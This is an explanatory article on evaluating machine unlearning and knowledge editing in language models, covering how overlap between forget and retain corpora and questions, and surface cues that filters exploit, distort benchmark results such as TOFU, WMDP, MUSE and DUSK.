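# Overlap between forget, retain and test questions in evaluations of machine unlearning and knowledge editing

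## How unlearning and knowledge editing are tested

Machine unlearning means trying to remove chosen knowledge from a trained language model, and knowledge editing means trying to replace one piece of a model's knowledge with another. Researchers test both by asking the altered model some questions about what should have changed and others about what should have stayed the same. The results depend a good deal on how those questions relate to one another and to the text they are based on.

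Both techniques exist because retraining a large model takes too much computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) report that Llama2-7b, a fairly small open model from Meta, took more than 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train. Their attempt to make it forget the Harry Potter novels took about one hour. Developers may need to remove information from a model because European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, authors have sued over copyrighted text, and some knowledge of biology or computer security could help an attacker.

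This section uses an invented example. A magazine profile of a cellist, Edda Marlow, gives her birthplace as Bergen, and a model was trained on the profile. Marlow asks the company behind the model to remove the profile. This makes her birthplace a target fact, and after successful unlearning the model should answer "Where was Edda Marlow born?" with a guess, a wrong town or an admission of ignorance. If the magazine instead corrects her birthplace to Stavanger, the model needs an edit. It should then answer "Stavanger" however the question is worded, and its answers about other people should not change. Specificity is the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

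In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge editing, which has a predefined end state, from unlearning, which removes something without necessarily replacing it. This makes unlearning harder to score. If an edit is meant to make a model answer "Stavanger", an evaluator can check for that answer, but no single answer is the right one for a model that has forgotten.

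### The retrained model as the reference

The usual solution is to compare the unlearned model with a retrained model, meaning one trained from the start without the text to be forgotten. The idea is older than large language models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to work prompted by privacy rules, which aimed for a model indistinguishable from one retrained on the reduced data. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, state the condition generally: for any score m and any body of text D, m(unlearned model, D) should roughly equal m(retrained model, D).

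The goal is therefore to match the retrained model's score on questions about the removed text, not to score zero. Lee and colleagues measured how closely answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions about a set of news articles, the original model scored 63.9 and the retrained model still scored 33.1. On questions about the Harry Potter novels, they scored 59.4 and 28.9. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, scored 0 on both sets, and also scored 0 on questions about what the model was supposed to keep. A score below the retrained model's misses the target, even though it appears better in any table where lower counts as better.

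Researchers outside the company usually can't retrain a commercial model without the text to be forgotten, because the training data is closed and retraining is very expensive. Those who want a retrained model for comparison therefore build a small one. They take a pretrained model that was not trained on the material, fine-tune one copy on the full dataset and another on the same dataset without the text to be forgotten, and use the second copy as the reference.

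### Four collections of text

An unlearning test uses up to four collections. The forget corpus is the training text whose influence should be removed, in this case the profile of Marlow. The retain corpus is the training text whose influence should stay, or in practice a sample of it. The forget questions cover what the model should no longer know, and the retain questions cover what it should still know.

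The literature does not consistently distinguish the corpora from the test questions. Lee and colleagues use "forget set" for a body of text, while *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks by Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), uses it for a list of test questions. The difference matters because the corpora determine what a retrained model would know, while the questions determine what the evaluator can observe, so a method can do badly on one and appear to do well on the other.

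Retain questions also differ in how closely they relate to the target. Qiu and colleagues separate a "neighbour set", close in meaning to what the model should forget, from a "world set" of general knowledge. In the Marlow case, a question about another Norwegian cellist would belong to the neighbour set, and a question about the boiling point of water would belong to the world set.

Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public repository and found that 82% evaluated with separate forget and retain questions. Five benchmarks accounted for almost half of the evaluations, and two of them, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers. The repository may be biased, as they concede, but evaluations are concentrated enough that a flaw in one or two question sets could affect much of what researchers believe about unlearning methods.

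### What five benchmarks contain

Who's Harry Potter, the earliest of the five described here, came out of Eldan and Russinovich's experiment. The forget corpus contains 3.1 million tokens (words or parts of words). According to *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), it combines the novels with generated discussions and blog posts about them. The forget questions are 300 prompts. For example, the original model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron and Hermione, while the altered model completes it with "a talking cat and a dragon". For the retain questions, Eldan and Russinovich used standard tests of reasoning and common sense. Scores fell slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.560 on HellaSwag. None of these tests concerns fantasy novels, British boarding schools or anything else close to the target.

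For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, which avoids the question of what a model already knew. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The pairs in the forget corpus are also the forget questions, and those in the retain corpus are also the first group of retain questions. Two further groups cover real authors and world facts, which are progressively less related to the forgotten authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

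WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tests unlearning of hazardous knowledge rather than particular documents. The forget corpus contains biology papers from PubMed and documents from GitHub, and the retain corpus is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The forget questions are multiple-choice items written by experts (3,668 by Qiu and colleagues' count), so they differ completely in form from the forget corpus. The retain questions come from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup.

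MUSE has two parts, News and Books. News divides BBC articles at random into text to forget, text to retain and text that no model saw. In Books, the Harry Potter novels are the text to forget, and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki are the text to retain. GPT-4 wrote the questions from short excerpts, and MUSE includes only those whose answer appeared word for word in the excerpt. MUSE also reserves separate retain text for use during unlearning, so that no method could train on the passages used to write the retain questions.

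The last benchmark, *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), provides neither a forget corpus nor a retain corpus. It supplies only the original model and the names of 200 famous people, because Jin and colleagues argue that nobody can find every document from which a model learned about someone like Stephen King. Researchers testing a method have to make their own forget corpus, for instance by first having the model write about the person. Jin and colleagues kept only forget questions that another open model, LLaMA3 8B, could already answer. Their neighbour questions concern people and things linked from the target's Wikipedia page.

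| Benchmark | Forget corpus | Retain corpus | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Novels, generated discussions, blog posts | None specified | 300 prompts to complete | General reasoning tests |
| TOFU | Pairs about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Pairs about the other authors | Same pairs as the forget corpus | Same pairs as the retain corpus; real authors; world facts |
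| WMDP | Biology papers, GitHub documents | Wikitext | Expert multiple choice | MMLU |
| MUSE News | BBC articles | Other BBC articles | GPT-4 questions on the forget articles | GPT-4 questions on retained articles |
| MUSE Books | Harry Potter novels | Fan-wiki pages | GPT-4 questions on the novels | GPT-4 questions on the wiki |
| RWKU | None: a name only | None | 13,131 items, over half of them adversarial | 11,379 neighbour items; general tests |

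Only TOFU and MUSE come with a model retrained without the forget corpus. For the other three benchmarks, nobody knows how such a model would answer, so the evaluator has to assume that lower scores on the forget questions and higher scores on the retain questions are better.

### Methods and scores in outline

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Each step changes the model's weights to make the forget corpus less probable, without protecting other knowledge. Gradient difference adds this protection through a retain loss, which trains the model in the ordinary way on the retain corpus. The method minimises −L(forget) + L(retain), where L is the average prediction error.

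Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget corpus as a set of rejected answers and compares its probability under the current model with its probability under the original. The training updates shrink as this ratio falls, which Lizzo and Heck credit for a much slower collapse than under gradient ascent. Maini and colleagues' version of preference optimisation toward refusals trains the model to answer forget questions with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer", again with a retain loss. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the main method proposed with WMDP, trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, move toward a fixed random direction.

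Accuracy is the simplest score and suits multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing should get about 25%, so accuracy near that level counts as forgetting.

To score free-form answers, most researchers use ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. This measures wording as much as knowledge. For example, one TOFU reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gave the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, even though it got the fact wrong. This helps explain why Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it was trained on any of its question-answer pairs, compared with 0.98 afterwards.

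Maini and colleagues added the truth ratio, a measure less tied to one phrasing. It divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one. They compare the distributions of this ratio in the unlearned and retrained models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and report the p-value as "forget quality". A high value means that the test found no difference, which does not show that the two models are alike. Even so, none of the four methods they tested reached 0.05 when the task was to forget only 1% of the authors.

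The remaining scoring method uses a model as the grader. For Who's Harry Potter, GPT-4 graded each completion from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. Such a grader can recognise a correct answer in unexpected words, but Qiu and colleagues caution that it is a black box with its own biases.

### How the collections overlap

In this example, the forget corpus is again the profile of Marlow, and the retain corpus contains a few hundred other articles on music and Norwegian towns. Scores on the forget questions can overstate or understate how well the model has forgotten the profile, and scores on the retain questions can understate or exaggerate the damage to its other knowledge.

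Suppose a history of Bergen in the retain corpus lists Marlow among the town's natives. Her birthplace is now a shared fact, and a model retrained on the retain corpus alone would still give it. Counting "Bergen" as a leak therefore overstates failure. It also overstates the success of a method that suppresses the answer everywhere, since the method is rewarded for removing a fact the model should have kept. This damage stays hidden unless a retain question covers the fact. If one does, no model can pass both sets of questions, because the retain question requires the answer that the forget question penalizes.

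The forget corpus can also overlap with the retain questions. Only the profile mentions that Edda Marlow studied under Tomas Reyl, but someone writing neighbour questions includes "Who taught Edda Marlow?" among the retain questions. A model that has perfectly unlearned the profile fails this question, and the evaluator wrongly records the failure as damage. Thaker and colleagues make the general point that effective unlearning should lower the retain score when retain questions correlate with the forget corpus.

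Whether "Bergen" counts as a leak depends on the purpose of the unlearning. It does not count as one by the standard of the retrained model. Qiu and colleagues, who think retraining is infeasible for large models, instead define the goal as a model that no longer memorises content from the text to forget but preserves all other content. It is unclear how that definition applies to content that appears both in that text and elsewhere. Where the purpose is safety, as with WMDP, a dangerous fact is equally dangerous whichever document supplied it. An evaluator with that purpose would be right to call the answer a failure, but by a stricter standard than removing one document's influence.

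Sometimes the forget and retain sets share an entity but no fact. For example, a festival programme in the retain corpus gives 1984 as the year of Marlow's debut. A crude method makes the model refuse every question that contains her name, so it also loses knowledge outside the target, which is called over-forgetting. A retain question about the debut would reveal this loss, but without one the forget score is perfect and the damage goes unnoticed. Conversely, an evaluator who asks only about Marlow and people close to her may mistake a local loss for a general decline.

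Wording matters most when the test repeats the training text. If the method trained on "Where was Edda Marlow born?" and the evaluator asks exactly the same question, a low score may show only that the model no longer responds to that wording. Given a paraphrase probe such as "Which town does the cellist Marlow come from?", the model may again answer "Bergen". That would be under-forgetting, and the test with the original question would have overstated the method's success. The same overlap hides damage to knowledge the model should retain, because a retain loss protects the sentences reused as retain questions and perhaps little else. Lee and colleagues kept their two bodies of retain text separate to prevent this.

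Questions can also overlap more loosely by sharing a template, such as "Where was X born?", even if they name different people. Unlearning the answer to "Where was Edda Marlow born?" may make the model worse at birthplace questions in general. Retain questions will detect this only if some of them use the same template, but if all of them do, they will exaggerate the damage to the model as a whole.

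Overlap is hardest to spot when the retained data never repeats a forgotten fact but allows it to be inferred. For example, one retained article states that Marlow is the twin sister of a painter, Jonas, and another that Jonas was born in Bergen. "In which town was Jonas Marlow's twin sister born?" is a multi-hop question, which requires combining the two facts. A model retrained without the forget data might well answer it correctly, in which case a correct answer is not evidence of failed unlearning. But if Marlow wanted her birthplace kept private, a test that omits this question overstates success. The same link between facts complicates tests of knowledge editing. If an edit changes Marlow's birthplace to Stavanger, the model's answer about Jonas should perhaps change too, and a retain question that expects "Bergen" would penalise a model for being consistent.

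Even when the forget and retain questions don't overlap at all, a system can pass the test without unlearning anything. If all the forget questions name Edda Marlow and all the retain questions are about chemistry, a filter that searches for her name will pass on both sets without changing what the model knows. When Thaker and colleagues tried a similar name filter on the TOFU benchmark, it blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions, and the answers to the retain questions stayed correct.

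## Facts that appear in both the forget corpus and the retain corpus

A retrained model would still know facts that appear in both corpora, such as Edda Marlow's birthplace in the earlier example, so the distortion these facts cause depends on how many of the forget questions cover them. Suppose an evaluator writes ten forget questions from the magazine profile, and the retain corpus answers four of them. A perfectly unlearned model gets those four right and shows a leak of 40%. If lower scores count as better, a model that refuses every question about Marlow ranks higher, with a leak of zero, because it has lost four facts it should have kept.

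Let r be the proportion of forget questions that concern shared facts, and call a fact unique if only the forget corpus states it. Then:

measured leak = (1 − r) × leak on unique facts + r × leak on shared facts

Good unlearning lowers leakage on facts that appear only in the forget corpus and keeps leakage on facts shared with the retain corpus at the level of a retrained model. A combined leakage score improves when either kind of leakage falls, so an evaluator has to know which questions concern shared facts to measure the two separately.

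### LUCID: taking shared facts out of the test

*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents LUCID, a program that tries to sort the questions automatically. LUCID represents each fact as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as (Edda Marlow, place of birth, Bergen).

LUCID first divides both corpora into passages and replaces pronouns and other indirect mentions with the names they refer to. An extraction model, REBEL-large, then lists the triples in each corpus, each consisting of two entities and the relation between them. LUCID deletes a triple from the forget collection if the same triple occurs in the retain collection. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then uses each remaining triple and its source passage to write questions that can be answered from the passage alone.

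Jiang and colleagues ran LUCID on both parts of MUSE, News and Books. Removing facts that also appeared in the retain corpus cut the forget collection by about a third in each part, from 24,763 to 16,912 facts for News and from 41,123 to 27,254 for Books. The remaining facts yielded 69,609 questions for News and 111,855 for Books.

The overlap seems to be worse among the facts that MUSE tests. Jiang and colleagues counted a triple as covered if both of its entities appeared in a MUSE question. Of the covered triples, 91 of 193 in News and 2,449 of 2,922 in Books are shared. This measure is loose because a question can mention two entities without asking how they are related. But a high figure for Books is plausible, since its retain corpus is a fan wiki about the same novels. That may partly explain why MUSE's retrained model could still answer some questions about the novels.

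To measure how much shared facts affect results, Jiang and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on News, once with 126,224 questions that included shared facts and once with the 69,609 that did not. The largest effect was on task vectors, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget corpus and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Including shared facts raised its ROUGE score from 0.22 to 0.28, a relative increase of 26.1%. For the other three methods, versions of gradient ascent and NPO with added protection for retained knowledge, the increase was between 19.7% and 20.0%.

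Jiang and colleagues also used an entailment score, in which a second model judges whether an answer means the same as the reference. Shared facts raised the task-vector score by 35.2%, from 0.34 to 0.46. The smallest increase was 32.4%, for NPO with a retain loss.

Shared facts make unlearning methods look worse than they are, because they inflate scores on forget questions, and a higher score there looks like a failure to forget. Jiang and colleagues conclude at one point that this inflation leads evaluators to overestimate how well unlearning works, but their numbers support the opposite conclusion.

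### The mixture formula with LUCID's figures

Jiang and colleagues also counted individual leaks, meaning answers that contained every word of the reference answer. After unlearning News with task vectors, the model leaked 18,166 answers on the full set of questions and 4,853 on the reduced set. Assuming that the reduced set is simply the full set without the shared-fact questions, the formula's terms are:

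| | Questions | Leaks | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique facts | 69,609 | 4,853 | 7.0% |
| Shared facts | 56,615 | 13,313 | 23.5% |
| All | 126,224 | 18,166 | 14.4% |

Here r is 56,615 / 126,224, or 0.449. Including the shared facts roughly doubles the apparent leak rate, from 7.0% to 14.4% (0.551 × 7.0% + 0.449 × 23.5%). Jiang and colleagues emphasise that removing the shared facts cuts the number of leaks by 73.3%, but this is partly because the test then has 45% fewer questions.

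The r in the formula is a proportion of questions, which can differ considerably from the proportion of facts. Shared facts made up 31.7% of the News facts but 44.9% of the questions, or about seven questions per shared fact and four per unique fact. Presumably, each passage that repeats a fact leads to new questions about it. If so, an evaluator who generates questions passage by passage would give the most weight to the facts most likely to be shared.

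On News, removing the shared facts changed the scores of the four methods but not their ranking. None of the methods made the model forget much. On the reduced set, the original model leaked 4,688 answers, the model treated with task vectors leaked slightly more, and the model treated with the best method still leaked 3,702. These comparisons use the original model as the baseline rather than a retrained one, so it is unclear how many of the remaining correct answers a model could give without training on the forget corpus.

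### Where exact matching goes wrong

LUCID recognises a shared fact only if the two triples match exactly. If the extraction model extracts (Edda Marlow, place of birth, Bergen) from the profile and (Bergen, notable native, Marlow) from the town history, the program treats the birthplace as unique and still counts a correct answer as a leak.

It can also merge different facts. Suppose the profile reports that Marlow won a national prize in 1990, and a retained article reports that she won the same prize in 2003. Both become (Edda Marlow, award received, national prize). LUCID then discards the 1990 award as shared, although only the profile mentions it, so nobody tests whether the model has forgotten it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that context can change what a triple means and describe the matching as an approximation.

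Extraction also introduces errors. When Jiang and colleagues checked 100 passages from each corpus by hand, the accuracy of the triples was 0.76 for News and 0.61 for Books. This check did not measure missed matches, which make the overlap look too small, or false matches, which make it look too large. The finding that about a third of the facts are shared is therefore a rough estimate, especially for Books.

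LUCID drops shared facts from the test, so even if the matching were perfect, the test would not show whether a model still knows them. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Jiang and colleagues leave tests of retained knowledge to future work.

### DUSK: giving shared facts their own score

DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), tests shared facts separately. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 120 professors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, covering details such as birthplace, department and office number. GPT-4 at first chose 2010 as the graduation year in nearly 40% of cases, so the researchers revised the prompts until the values were more varied. Otherwise, even a retrained model could have answered many forget questions by guessing the most common year.

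They produced five documents from these profiles in different styles, including an interview, a feature story and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve more who appear nowhere else. One document serves as the forget corpus and the other four as the retain corpus. A retrained model's training data therefore still covers the sixty shared professors but not the twelve who appear only in the forget document.

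Three of DUSK's seven scores use ROUGE on questions about unique forget facts, shared facts and unique retain facts. A fourth, for verbatim memorisation, gives the model the start of a passage from the forget document and measures how closely its continuation follows the original. This score should fall even for passages about shared professors, because the model should retain the shared facts without reproducing the forget document's wording. A fifth averages results on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

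The remaining two scores rely on a membership inference attack, which uses a model's word probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. Jeung and colleagues measure how well the attack distinguishes the forget document from text about 120 other professors whom no model has seen. With AUC as the measure of that success:

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

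Retain deviation is the absolute value of the same quantity, computed on the retain corpus instead of the forget document. The comparison with a retrained model is essential because even a perfectly unlearned model would still contain facts about the professors who appear in both corpora, so the forget document would seem more familiar than unseen text.

Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods on LLaMA-3-8B. The last column below is calculated from their scores and shows what an evaluator would get by drawing forget questions evenly from all 72 professors in the forget document, so that r is 60/72.

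| Model | Unique forget facts | Shared facts | Unique retain facts | Pooled forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 59.5 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 51.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 68.3 |
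| NPO + retain loss | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 49.9 |
| NPO + KL term | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 49.0 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 57.9 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 32.5 |

The KL term penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain corpus. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised passages and then subtracts a task vector.

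After every method, the model still scored far higher on the unique forget facts than a retrained model would, and it had lost many shared facts. The pooled score obscures both problems. If lower is better, TAU has by far the best pooled score, at 32.5. But plain gradient ascent removed more of the unique facts, scoring 24.3 on them against TAU's 27.5. TAU's pooled score is lower only because TAU did more damage to the shared facts.

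Comparing pooled scores with the retrained model's does not solve this, because under-forgetting of unique facts raises the score, over-forgetting of shared facts lowers it, and the two can cancel. With NPO's figures, the pooled score would match the retrained model's if about 60% of the questions concerned shared facts, even though NPO is far from the retrained model on both kinds of fact.

In eight of the nine cases, the shared facts suffered a larger relative loss than the unique retain facts, which Jeung and colleagues take as evidence that knowledge in both corpora is especially vulnerable. RMU reduced scores on both kinds of fact by about a quarter. Scores on the general tests fell by only 1% to 12%, so they gave little indication of the damage to shared facts. The membership attack showed that most methods suppressed the forget document too strongly and also disturbed the model's behaviour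 on the retain corpus. NPO left too many traces of the forget document and also disturbed behaviour on the retain corpus.

The stopping rule makes the methods harder to compare. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first epoch in which the score on unique retain facts fell below 70. They meant this to bring the methods to a similar level of damage, but some ended just under 70 and others near 51. The rule also guarantees that every method in the table looks harmful. The comparison between shared and unique retain facts is more reliable, since both scores come from the same model at the same point.

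DUSK also simplifies how facts overlap. The facts about each professor are either all shared or all unique, so a filter listing the names of the twelve professors with unique facts could separate the two groups perfectly. By contrast, Marlow's birthplace is shared but her teacher's name appears only in the profile, so a method that reacts to her name cannot treat the two facts differently.

### Forget and retain facts in the same passage

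Facts about one person often share a paragraph, and a removal request may cover only some of them. Marlow might want the name of her teacher removed but not the list of her recordings. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested whether unlearning is harder when the facts to forget and the facts to keep appear in the same paragraph. They fine-tuned models on the same invented facts written in different forms, then applied gradient ascent or task vectors.

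One study ran each method at a range of strengths and plotted how much knowledge remained of the target facts against how much remained of the other facts. The normalised area under that curve is about 0.5 when a method removes both kinds of fact at the same rate, and higher when it removes the target facts faster. When each training text contained one fact, the area was generally around or above 0.6. When the same facts were combined in paragraphs and only one or a few from each paragraph were targeted, the area dropped to about 0.5 in almost every case. The exception was gradient ascent on Llama2-7B with an extended version of TOFU.

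Results improved when every fact in a paragraph was a target. They also improved when each fact had its own sentence, even though the target facts still shared a paragraph with the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that interwoven wording links the facts during training, so changing one affects the others.

This affects how far results carry over from one benchmark to another. TOFU, which has separate question-answer pairs and whole authors to forget, is close to the easiest arrangement in these experiments. A method that does well there may fail on a magazine profile where only two sentences must be forgotten. A poor result on such a profile may come from the way the text was written as much as from the method.

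Wu and colleagues also varied how many wordings of each fact the model saw in training. Using three wordings of the target facts made unlearning harder, while using three wordings of the retained facts made it easier. Using three wordings of both improved unlearning overall. The model also saw the reworded facts in more texts, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of rewording and repetition. All of these models learned the facts through fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for facts learned in pretraining.

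### Facts that pretraining text repeats

LUCID can compare only the two corpora it receives. A fact may also appear in the model's pretraining text, where well-known facts recur thousands of times. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces the UNLamb benchmark to test whether this matters. UNLamb has about 11,600 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ranks them by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The paper uses page views as a proxy for frequency in the pretraining text, which it did not count directly.

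Before any fine-tuning on these questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% and 0.051 on the least popular 15%. If the forget corpus is the set of question-answer pairs used in fine-tuning, a model retrained without the popular pairs should still know roughly half the answers, so pushing an unlearned model's score to zero would be over-forgetting. Borisiuk and colleagues have the stricter aim of a model that behaves as if it had never seen the facts anywhere, and no retrained model is available to compare with that.

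They fine-tuned the model on all the questions, after which it answered nearly all of them correctly, and then tried to remove either the most popular or the rarest 10%. They conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first. Gradient ascent lowered the score on rare facts to 0.633 and left the retain score at 0.867. With the same settings, it lowered the score on popular facts to 0.191 and left the retain score at 0.409. NPO also lowered the score on popular facts (to 0.411) more than the score on rare facts (to 0.763), and removing the popular facts again did more damage.

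Some of that damage reflects the greater amount of forgetting. For each point lost on the retain questions, NPO removed 3.9 points of rare knowledge and 3.7 points of popular knowledge. By the same measure, gradient ascent was less selective with popular facts, removing 2.8 points of rare knowledge but only 1.4 points of popular knowledge. Gradient difference hardly affected popular facts. On a different model, Gemma 7B, popular facts were harder to remove. Gradient ascent reduced their score only from 0.91 to 0.85, while the score on rare facts fell from 0.46 to 0.25. The effect of popularity therefore depends on the method and the model.

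### Copies left out of the forget corpus

Sometimes text counts as retained only because nobody found it when assembling the forget corpus. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* using CleanSlate, a benchmark that covers 4,616 songs and 50 books. It concerns word-for-word recitation, so the model should stop reproducing a song's lyrics but still be able to answer factual questions about the song.

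Copies and quotations can appear in unexpected documents. Jha and colleagues found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Elsewhere they found the song's lyrics in a Python file and its chorus in a sandwich review. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched text in a corpus compiled before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. These searches required exact matches, so they could miss copies with different capitalisation or spacing, much as LUCID misses reworded facts.

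If the forget corpus includes only the official lyrics, a retrained model would still be trained on the copies in the retain corpus and might still recite the song. The songwriter would have good reason to object, but the problem would be the choice of forget corpus, and a better unlearning method would not necessarily fix it.

Jha and colleagues tested requests to suppress 50 works at a time. They built forget corpora by searching training text for matches, then ran SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, on those corpora. Averaged over six models, this removed only 21 to 22% of the passages that the model could previously reproduce from the requested works, and 23 to 26% of such passages from works outside the request. When they instead used the exact test passages as the forget corpus, SimNPO removed 99.4% of the passages from the requested works and 86.3% of those from other works.

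The poor results with searched text also depended on the unlearning method. With the same search results on three of the models, suppression of the requested works was 10.5% with SimNPO and 98.2% with UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs. But UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5% of the reproducible passages from other works. Jha and colleagues suggest that passages from different works may be correlated, so finding more copies of the requested song would not by itself protect other works.

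## Forget and retain questions that a surface cue can tell apart

To avoid shared facts, an evaluator may write retain questions on topics unrelated to the forget questions. A method can then pass by using any cue in the prompt that separates the two groups, such as a name, a subject or a stock phrase. The name filter in the Edda Marlow example passed this way.

Suppose a filter stands in front of an unchanged model and flags a share a of the forget questions and a share b of the retain questions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, suppose also that each flagged question gets a random answer, which is right 25% of the time. If the original model scores F% on the forget questions and R% on the retain questions, and the filter's mistakes have nothing to do with difficulty, then:

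forget accuracy = 25a + (1 − a)F

retain accuracy = 25b + (1 − b)R

If a filter flags every forget question and no retain question, and flagged questions get random answers, the filtered model scores 25% on four-choice forget questions and keeps its original accuracy on the retain questions. On a benchmark such as WMDP, that is a perfect result, even though the underlying model has lost no knowledge.

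### Filters that pass TOFU and WMDP

Thaker and colleagues tried a filter on TOFU that searches the question and the model's answer for the full name of any author on the forget list. If it finds one, it replaces the answer with a fixed apology. It blocked every forget question when the task was to forget 1% or 5% of the authors. In the 10% task it blocked 99.7%, missing one pair that contained only the author's last name. It did not change the answers to retain questions or to questions about real authors and world facts.

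The filter works because every TOFU pair gives the author's full name in the question or the answer. TOFU's truth ratio offers some protection, since the filter gives any answer containing the name a probability of zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. Thaker and colleagues also concede that a retrained model would not respond with a fixed apology. An evaluator who reports only accuracy or ROUGE would notice neither problem.

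Some published unlearning methods also rely on sorting prompts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed ECO in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. ECO does not change the model's weights. A small classifier estimates the probability that a prompt concerns the target. If the probability is high enough, ECO adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words, before the model processes them. On WMDP, ECO lowered the biology accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 64.2% to 24.7%. Its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%, and the scores of four larger models, with up to 236 billion parameters, were also unchanged to a tenth of a point. In the formula's terms, a is close to 1 and b is close to 0.

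Thaker and colleagues examined the first version of ECO and found that its WMDP classifier had learned from the test questions, not from the forget corpus. The testing software introduces each question with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and a topic. The topic generally included the word "college" for MMLU questions but not for WMDP questions, which let the classifier separate the two sets perfectly. When they removed this introduction, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

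In a later version, Liu and colleagues trained the WMDP classifier on synthetic questions and kept the real ones for evaluation, so the 37% does not describe that classifier. They also report that ECO could suppress law while leaving accuracy on jurisprudence at 74.1%, whereas RMU reduced it to 37.0%. Law is harder to separate from jurisprudence than biology is from general knowledge. But if the software still named the subject before each question, the classifier could have used that name to tell law from jurisprudence. Repeating the test without the sentence naming the subject would show whether it did.

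A simpler explanation for ECO's lack of side effects on TOFU is that its classifier was trained on the entire forget corpus, which also supplies TOFU's forget questions.

Thaker and colleagues then trained their own classifier, a single linear layer on top of Llama-2-7B. When trained on the WMDP corpora, it did no better than chance on the test questions, probably because scraped articles look so different from multiple-choice questions. They therefore trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions instead and tested it on the other half. The RMU figures below come from the full test, so the comparison is approximate.

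| Accuracy (%) | Original model | RMU | Classifier, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 34.8 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 49.4 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 54.1 |

If flagged questions got random answers, the formula implies that the classifier flagged about 83% of the biology questions, 53% of the chemistry questions, 22% of the cybersecurity questions and 12% of MMLU. Even this crude filter matched RMU on biology and did far less damage to virology. It may have recognised the subject matter, the style of the questions or both, so an accuracy of about 31% on WMDP biology does not by itself show that a model has lost its knowledge.

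### Two questions in one prompt

One fix is to put a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt, so that treating the whole prompt as either kind gets one of the questions wrong. Thaker and colleagues did this with TOFU. In their example, the first question asks for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget), and the second asks for the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember).

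A retrained model answered the first question with a vague, invented remark about an author of historical fiction, and the second with Ampomah's name. A model trained to refuse replied that it was not sure it could help, which is over-forgetting because it lost a fact it should have kept. ECO let the whole prompt through and the model named both authors, which is under-forgetting. Both the refusing model and ECO give usable answers when the retain question is asked alone.

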